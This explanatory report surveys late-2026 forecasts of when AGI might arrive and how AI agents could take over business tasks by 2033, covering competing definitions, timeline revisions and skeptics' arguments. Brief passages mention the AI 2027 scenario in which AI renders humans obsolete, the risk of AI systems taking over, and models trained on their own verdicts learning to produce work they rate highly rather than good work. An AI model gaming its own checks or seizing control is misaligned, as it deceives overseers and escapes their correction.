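# When AGI might arrive, and how AI agents could change business tasks by 2033

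## What is being forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all non-physical work at least as well as skilled people. Informed forecasters differ by decades about when it will exist. A nearer-term question is how much office work AI agents, which companies already use, will take over in the next three to seven years. Counted from early December 2026, that window runs from the end of 2029 to the end of 2033. Answering one question does not settle the other, because agents well short of AGI could change a finance department a great deal by 2030, and AGI could exist for years before most finance departments used it.

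### What an agent does

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or company software. A chatbot stops after producing an answer, but an agent works in a loop. The model produces an instruction, such as to open a file or search for a name. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which produces the next instruction. The loop runs until the work is complete or the agent hands it back to a person.

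Suppose a company receives an invoice for 40 office chairs, and an employee tells an agent to deal with it. The agent opens the email and its attachment and copies out the supplier's name, the amount and the order number. It looks up the order in the purchasing system and finds that the price matches, but the warehouse record shows that only 38 chairs arrived. It asks the supplier for a corrected invoice and leaves a note on file explaining why payment is on hold. Two days later the new invoice arrives. The agent reads its note, enters the payment and queues it for a manager to approve. Each step is easy, but an early mistake, such as a misread order number, spoils everything after it. This is one reason researchers track an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the agent completes successfully a stated share of the time.

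Checking the warehouse record is a task, and the chain from email to payment is a process. Everything the finance department does, from invoices to the annual accounts, is a function. A job is the set of tasks one person does. The clerk who used to handle invoices probably also phones suppliers, helps close the books each month and trains new colleagues, so an agent can take over the whole process and still leave much of the clerk's job.

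In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described two changes that have made such agents more practical. The first is that agents can now operate software from the screen. They used to reach a program mainly through a connector, a piece of code that someone had to write for it, and plenty of office software offered no way to attach one. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, can use a mouse and keyboard, as an employee does. The second change is note-taking. Brockman said that two years earlier, people in the field would have thought agents needed to hold far more text in view at once, but having them write things down has worked surprisingly well. He has a product to sell, but he also said that companies still need guardrails and oversight for what these agents do.

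### Rival definitions of AGI

Brockman thinks Astra may be the model that people later call the first AGI, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes both. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the magazine he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The dispute is hard to settle because, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither executive named a definition or a test, and the field has no generally accepted test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), notes that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago. Two prominent researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued in 2023 that language models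 were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers planning their route from the valley can see the cloud clearly, but once they are in the haze they cannot agree on whether they have entered it.

Forecasters who want others to be able to check their dates have to write down their threshold for AGI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, has a careful definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the version that panelists used in April and May 2026. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the word AGI and instead forecasts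 a series of milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes them. OpenAI's charter has a much looser definition, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Cost and other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, LEAP | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, in every primarily non-physical occupation | On sale commercially; running cost at most five times that of equivalent human labor |
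| Automated Coder, AI Futures Project | Code so well that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | May use 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, AI Futures Project | Replace all human researchers in AI software research, matching the best of them at choosing and interpreting experiments | Must also be an Automated Coder; may use a further 1% of computing power for the research judgment |
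| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, AI Futures Project | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; the working test is the ability to automate 95% of US remote jobs | Three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources; need not do all the jobs at once |
| AGI, OpenAI charter | "Outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | "Highly autonomous"; no cost limit |

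Automated Coder is the first of the AI Futures Project's milestones, and it covers one occupation. A company could have it while its agents still handled payroll badly. Superhuman AI Researcher adds the judgment that research needs. The project expects general ability to follow, though it calls its translation from research skill to general skill very rough.

OpenAI's definition could be met before any of these or after all of them, depending on how it is read. If "most" means 51%, only office work counts, and the AI is compared with an average employee, the bar is well below LEAP's. But farming, nursing and building are economically valuable too, and if they count, the definition requires capable robots, which none of the others does. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, prefers the term "powerful AI" and sets a higher bar. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early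 2027?* quotes Anthropic's description of AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

LEAP's AGI and the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI are similar, and either could come first. The AI Futures Project's definition requires more skill, since a top expert is much better than a professional at the 90th percentile, but LEAP's requires a product that people can buy at an affordable price. A highly capable model that is unreleased and prohibitively expensive might therefore meet the project's definition but not LEAP's.

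A difference between two forecast dates does not show that one forecaster is more optimistic if the forecasts define AGI differently. Wording alone can change the answer substantially. According to the AI Futures Project, a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the point when all occupations become fully automatable. These dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation is a set of tasks.

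A forecast date also depends on the assumptions behind it. The AI Futures Project now forecasts how development would go if it went as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes, for example, a government stepping in to slow it. LEAP asked panelists when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and any real-world delay would push that date back.

### Ability, use and employment

Forecasts of automation often fail to distinguish three events: an AI can do a task, firms use it for that task, and firms employ fewer people. Suppose 20 people answer customer emails at an online furniture shop. In 2027 the owner tests an agent on last year's emails and finds that it writes a good reply nine times out of ten. At that point the agent can do the task, but the shop hasn't started using it and still employs all 20 people.

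Before using the agent, the owner has to connect it to the order and refund systems, decide how much it may refund without asking, arrange to pass the hard tenth of the mail to a person, and perhaps wait for the current helpdesk contract to end. If the agent goes live in 2029 and at first answers only questions about deliveries, the 20 employees will spend their days on other problems, such as broken table legs and angry customers. The shop might shrink the team to 14 by 2032 by not replacing people who leave. It might also keep all 20, because sales have grown or because customers write more often once replies are instant. A forecast that "AI will automate customer email by 2027" is right about this shop if it means that an agent can do the work, two years early if it means that the shop uses one, and possibly wrong if it means that the shop needs fewer employees. These changes can also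 happen in a different order, since a nervous owner might stop hiring before the agent works.

Price is one reason firms might not use an AI for work it can do. An AI that cost five times as much as the clerk it matched would still meet LEAP's definition of AGI, but few firms would use it for routine correspondence.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates the delay between AGI's arrival and its widespread use at work. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from then until AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. These are one person's guesses, but because he estimates the gap separately, a reader can accept his date for the technology or his date for the workplace without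 accepting both. The two are harder to separate in other published forecasts. Ord cites a median of 2045 from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, for the "full automation of remote work", and a median of 2032 from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for AI that learns white-collar work on the job as easily as a human. Patel's wording describes an ability, while Erdil's could describe either an ability or work that AI has actually taken over, so some of the 13-year difference may not reflect disagreement about the technology.

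### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The mode is the year with the highest probability. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. For a group of forecasters, "median" can also mean the middle answer. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the event comes before it and a 10% chance that it comes later or never.

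Ord examines the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI that Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, held in early 2026. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The most likely year comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided, since AI cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed for decades. Each year after 2028 was less likely than 2028 itself, but together those years held most of the probability.

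Confusing the most likely year with the median leads to false news reports. AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that newspapers had compared its old most likely year, 2027, with newer median forecasts and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but by less than the comparison suggested. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved up his median for a related milestone, Automated Coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

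Some median forecasts are conditional. The median expert in LEAP expects AGI by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability that it will arrive before 2100 is 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

For someone planning for 2029 to 2033, the useful number is the probability that AGI arrives before or during those years. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, gave a 28% chance in early 2026 that it would arrive by the end of the current US presidential term in January 2029, and another 35% for the following term. That makes 63% by January 2033, with more than a third left for later. Ord's median is 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad, but he still sees about a one-in-five chance within five years. Although their best single guesses differ, it would be irresponsible to plan for only one outcome under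 either forecast.

There are three main views of what AI will do by 2033. One is that AI will be able to do all office work within a few years. Another is that agents still lack abilities a worker needs, such as learning on the job. The third is that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies, however able it becomes. People who hold these views disagree about whether the tasks agents can do will keep getting longer, whether agents that do well on tests will also do well at paid work, and whether AI is speeding up the research that improves it. They also disagree about how fast companies will hand work over to agents, and whether people will lose their jobs as a result.

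## The view that AI will be able to do all office work within a few years

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed case that AI will soon be able to do any desk job. It assumes that AI will take over more and more of the work of building better AI, so that many years' worth of progress happens in one or two. The case therefore doesn't depend on today's agents being able to do these jobs. The heads of the largest AI companies have made similar forecasts with less explanation.

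### The argument in five steps

1. Agents complete longer and longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each new model's time horizon on software tasks. In April 2026 Kokotajlo put the doubling time of that horizon at four months, and Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, put it at four and a half. If the horizon doubles every four months, an agent that can do a one-day task this December can do an eight-day task next December and a 64-day task the year after. This step depends on the trend continuing.

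2. AI takes over coding before other office work. A computer can often check within seconds whether a program works, so agents get quick feedback, and AI companies want the tool for their own engineers. Customers want it too. By early February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was bringing in money at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. The open question is whether agents that pass coding tests also do well at paid work.

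3. Automated coding, followed by automated research, speeds up AI development. Engineers with good agents can build and run experiments sooner. Once AI also has good judgment about which experiments are worth running, a company needs fewer of them for the same progress, and each improved model speeds up work on the next. How far this goes depends on what else holds research back, especially the supply of computing power.

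4. The faster research produces AI that can do any desk job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reasons that a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher can use it to build better AI, and so will quickly reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI. This depends on whether AI that excels at research can also master work such as negotiating with a supplier, where months may pass before anyone knows if a decision was right.

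5. Firms that use such AI outcompete firms that don't. An insurer whose agents settle claims overnight at a tenth of the old cost can cut its prices, and its rivals must follow or lose customers. The timing depends on how fast companies hand over work, and the effect on employment depends on whether they then need fewer people.

This view depends most on the claim that AI speeds up AI research. The claim lets forecasters concentrate on one occupation, AI research, and expect automated researchers to develop the other abilities an office worker needs. Otherwise they would have to extend a separate trend for each ability, and nobody measures many of them. Forecasters can also reply to people who think agents lack something essential, such as learning on the job, that automated researchers could work on that problem too. But the strength of that reply depends on the evidence that automated researchers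 are coming soon.

The claim about competition has the least support. The AI Futures Project mainly forecasts what AI will be able to do, not how employers will use it.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents the argument as a story about an invented company, OpenBrain. In the story, agents in mid-2025 can order a burrito or add up a budget spreadsheet, but they are unreliable. Coding automation arrives in early 2026 and a Superhuman AI Researcher in September 2027. The story then splits into two endings. Developers slow down in one and keep racing in the other. By 2029 in the racing ending, "Humans realize that they are obsolete", and only a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a concrete scenario gives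 other people something definite to agree or disagree with.

The forecasters' own dates have since moved later and then earlier again. The table gives medians unless it says otherwise.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, with *AI 2027* | Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2028 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2031 |
| January 2026, after the December 2025 model | Automated Coder in late 2029; Top-Expert-Dominating AI at the end of 2030 | Automated Coder in early 2032; Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2035 |
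| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028; Top-Expert-Dominating AI about 1.5 years earlier than before | Automated Coder in mid-2030; Top-Expert-Dominating AI about 1.5 years earlier than before |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | Slightly earlier |
| November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

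The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025, partly because the group corrected its forecasting model. In December it also tried a cruder method, extrapolating from revenue. The leading AI companies were then making about $20 billion a year, and that figure was growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, nearly the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this some weight but noted that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

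By April 2026, time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. He had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he cut that to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved by a year and a half in total, so a good part of the shift came from his revised judgment of what the job requires.

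In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a person or team. An uplift of 1x means no speedup, so the method tracks the amount above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making the AI companies' programmers twice as fast, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. On these estimates, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

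That date depends heavily on the starting figure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an April survey. Starting from 1.1x gives a date of autumn 2029, and starting from 4x gives autumn 2027. Much of the disagreement about the future therefore comes from different estimates of how much AI helps now.

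A new estimate of the current pace of AI progress caused the largest revision. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would contribute that much by November. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to "automate all white-collar work" would arrive before 2028.

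Their definition falls short of "all" office work, since its working test is 95% of US remote jobs. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

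### The condition that nobody slows development down

The November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before August the group was unclear about this, and its members made different assumptions, so the older dates in the table are not strictly comparable with the newer ones.

Some slowing has already begun. Lotz (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

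These measures would hardly affect a business plan for 2029. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the group's model to estimate the delays:

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before each new model is used for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
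| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He put the effect of the pretraining delay at only two or three days, though he thought that estimate slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the waits have so little effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their figures also come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent confirmation.

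In July 2026, the forecasters proposed a far longer delay, holding back superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They are trying to prevent the outcome they forecast, and if governments took their advice, companies would have very different AI available between 2029 and 2033.

### What the heads of AI companies forecast

By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about spring 2030, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. The three do not share a definition of AGI, however. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind uses the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. OpenAI's charter defines it more loosely, but Sam Altman, the company's head, has also said that OpenAI is aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In an October 2025 livestream he said OpenAI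 hoped to have AI that works at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. These are company goals, which are weaker claims than predictions.

Amodei (2026) has been the most specific. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could be "as little as 1–2 years away", which means between January 2027 and January 2028, but that it "could also be considerably further out". He summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By his definition, the AI must outdo Nobel Prize winners, be able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and work alone for days or weeks. Its owner must also be able to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

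Amodei later described faster progress but gave no new date. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. On November 30, he wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". He said it could not yet build its own successors without any human involvement, but might be able to soon.

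Amodei also predicted in May 2025 that AI could wipe out roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, or by May 2030 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). In late November, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) reported a softer version, that AI could replace "some" of these jobs within five years. If those five years start from the new report, the deadline has moved to late 2031.

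Anthropic has also published three scenarios for the US job market. In the one that made headlines, one in five white-collar jobs disappears in four years (Jassem, 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*). The scenario describes what could happen under certain assumptions and is not a prediction.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he and his colleagues "don’t see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, presented this as a refutation of Amodei, but a forecast for 2030 can still come true even if AI had no significant effect by mid-2026. Nearly all the predicted job losses would then have to happen in less than four years.

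These executives benefit financially if people believe them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for slower development in September, Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. People are more likely to believe in a market that large if they think AI will soon do most office work.

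They also see models before the public does. Amodei described the acceleration in September, and METR's later estimate from inside Anthropic supports him. He has good information about how fast research is moving in his own company, but much less about how quickly an insurer or a law firm will reorganize. His statements about research therefore deserve more weight than his forecasts of job losses.

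### What it means for a business planning for 2029 to 2033

If the November forecast is right, AI that can do nearly any desk job will probably exist by the end of 2028. A finance director could then assume an agent can manage all of the month-end accounts, and would need to ask what it costs, who is responsible for its mistakes and how soon competitors will use one.

Long commitments would become risky. Suppose a company signs a contract in 2028 that pays an outside firm per invoice until 2033. If agents can do the same work for a fraction of the price by 2029, the company will overpay for four years. A shorter contract, or one the company could cancel for a small fee, would limit the loss. A custom software project that takes three years to finish would carry the same risk, as would a training scheme that prepares graduates for jobs they would start in 2031.

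Treating the forecast as certain would also be risky. A company that dismisses its accounts team in 2027 because it expects agents to take over soon will have nobody to close the books if the agents don't arrive until 2032. Mowshowitz is mainly concerned with safety, but his advice is also sensible for a finance department. He says a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than the forecast allows, and also bad if it fails when events take longer.

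Many people who hold this view would consider staffing and contracts minor compared with the risk of AI systems taking over, which no purchasing policy protects a company against. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks this could happen within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz, and has called for a pause.

### What would change its holders' minds

METR's estimate was the main reason the forecast dates moved earlier, so evidence against it would do the most to move them later. METR says it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If it were 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be much smaller than the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's central estimate.

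Slow progress has changed such forecasts before. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that its author had thought quite plausible. Kokotajlo also compares events with the story in *AI 2027* and adjusts his dates to match, so he would move them later if the pace dropped. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo put real progress at about 65% of the story's pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

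His colleagues have named obstacles that their model may miss. Lifland thinks a shortage of suitable training data could slightly delay an Automated Coder. Brendan Halstead suggests that uplift could grow more slowly if agents became limited mainly by poor judgment or bad behavior, which may be harder to improve than technical skill. In August, he cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems.

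Some researchers at AI companies expect an Automated Coder by 2029. The AI Futures Project gives their predictions limited weight because many other researchers expect it later. But the group wrote in April that if nobody at the companies expected it by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think it won't happen by then.

If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and nobody has slowed development much, the November forecast will have been wrong. Mowshowitz says he would be surprised if there were still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. A company planning for 2029 to 2033 will therefore know how both predictions turned out before that period begins.

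## The view that agents still lack abilities a worker needs

Other forecasters expect agents to become very useful but not to replace employees soon. They think jobs require abilities that more of the same training may not produce, above all the ability to learn from months of experience. Most of them therefore expect AGI in the 2030s or later, although the view's best-known advocate abandoned that forecast in November 2026.

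### Learning on the job

AI models normally lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job after release. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and they don't change while customers use it. A new accounts clerk, by contrast, spends the first six months picking up things that nobody wrote down. The clerk learns that one supplier always bills freight separately and that the warehouse manager rounds delivery counts up, and by summer makes far fewer mistakes than in January.

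In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that this gap helps explain why large companies had got so little ordinary work out of AI. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick clips for social media. He rated them five out of ten, and they stayed there while his human editors kept improving. If he rewrote a few of a model's paragraphs, its next suggestions got better, but it lost that improvement when the session ended.

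The usual substitute is to give the model more to read, either instructions from the company or notes that the agent keeps for itself. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that text in front of a model is like working memory, while what it absorbed in training is more like a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. An agent that opens the supplier's file can therefore apply the freight rule exactly. Patel objects that written instructions can't teach many skills. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who must then play Charlie Parker from those instructions.

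How much this matters depends on the job, since a freight rule is easier to write down than a client's taste in video editing. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Patel's problem is mostly about organizing information. He bet that a model with a tagged archive of his posts and their performance could easily advise him on format, and expected something that feels like rapid adaptation by 2027. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, replied that in his experience, once he works out how to make AI do something, the method keeps working.

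Retraining changes a model's weights, but someone has to arrange it for each skill. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recalls a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. But the biologist's lab would need another round of training for its next small task, and a lab that prepares its slides differently would need separate training for the same task.

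New training can also damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so he has a stake in that claim. He also thinks language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence.

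In reply to Patel's June essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that retraining and human learning differ only in degree. People notice whether something went well and adjust, and a model could do the same. Models are worse at judging their own success and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt saw progress on both. He also thought that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning was limiting agents in most useful tasks.

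### Judgment without quick feedback

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where feedback is quick, as in coding. Feedback is slower when a credit manager decides whether to give a struggling customer another 60 days to pay. The result may take a year to emerge, and even then nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. According to 80,000 Hours, many people in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and coding would carry over to messier work, and forecasts of AGI's arrival moved later during 2025 as that hope faded.

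AI companies try to fill the gap by paying doctors, PhDs and other specialists to write questions and model answers, and by buying practice versions of office software. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers tried to write down specialists' reasoning as rules. A model trained this way does well on cases like those the experts thought of, but a credit manager's value lies in handling the other cases.

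Patel also takes the spending as evidence that the companies don't expect models to learn on the job soon. If they did, he argues, they wouldn't bother to train models on every program in advance. This inference is weaker than it looks, because Patel himself concedes that it makes sense to teach common tools once instead of leaving it to each customer. A company with a product to sell this year would teach them in advance even if it expected a much better product in three years.

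### Long projects and unnoticed mistakes

Someone running an office move has to remember in June why the team rejected a cheaper lease in February. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long projects condense their earlier work into summaries. Patel found in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Code would often undo an improvement after condensing a session, because the summary left out the reason for the change. Notes have since worked better than many people expected, as Brockman said of OpenAI's agents. But an agent still has to guess which details will matter four months later, while a person usually remembers more than they wrote down.

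An agent also needs to detect its own errors. Suppose it handles 95 of 100 invoices correctly. If it flags the other five, a clerk checks only those. If it processes all 100 with equal confidence, the clerk has to check every one, and the company saves much less.

Some companies add a critic agent to review the first agent's work. This helps when the critic has independent evidence, such as a bank record to compare with the payment. If both agents run on the same model and read the same misleading email, they can easily make the same mistake. Training a model on its own verdicts may also teach it to produce work that it rates highly instead of work that is good. Greenblatt calls the missing skill "robust self-verification", which means judging one's own work correctly even when those judgments are used for training.

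### What the best-known advocates have said

In October 2025 Karpathy said that "the decade of agents" was more accurate than the "year of agents". He meant agents that a company could treat like an employee or an intern. He said existing agents weren't intelligent enough for that, couldn't use computers well, and couldn't remember what people told them. He thought these problems were solvable, and he based his ten-year estimate on intuition after about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

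Ten weeks later Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to 夕小瑶科技说's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that by March he hadn't written a line of code in months. In May he joined Anthropic to build a team that would use Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to henry's *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职* (2026), which also covers unconfirmed rumors in July that he had left. Karpathy has changed his mind about coding agents, but none of these statements includes a new date for an agent that could do an employee's whole job.

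Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they learn to new situations. He thought the field was moving from an age of scaling, when companies could rely on making models bigger, to an age of research. He said a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, which would be between 2030 and 2045.

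Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models are the right starting point. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an AI needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions before it acts. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on this idea. As one example of the limits of language models, he said in 2022 that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but within months a language model could answer such questions easily.

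Patel has given the most specific dates, and they have changed the most.

| When he made the forecast | What AI would do | His date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week | 50% chance by 2028 |
| June 2025 | Learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does | 50% chance by 2032 |
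| December 2025 | Fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, his definition of AGI | In the next decade or two |
| November 2026 | Match or beat the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

The first two dates rest on loose analogies. Patel thought that agents in 2025 were about as good at using computers as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had been at language. It took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He chose 2032 for learning on the job because seven years is a long time in AI, about as long as had passed since GPT-1.

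Others still hold a view close to his old one. Lambert (2026) wrote in October, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Even Erdil sees about a 20% chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

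### Whether mathematics is a fair test

People who expect AGI sooner point out that AI keeps getting past supposed barriers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes how this changed his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of seven problems chosen in 2000 for million-dollar prizes. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Amodei why models that knew so much weren't connecting ideas from different fields to make discoveries.

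The usual answer is that mathematics can be checked exactly and most office work can't. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and keep only those that work. A company can't test a thousand apologies on an angry client. The same pattern appears in software. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%, but the very large tasks that impressed him were easy and cheap to check.

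Even within mathematics, some work is hard to check. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was worth having. Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

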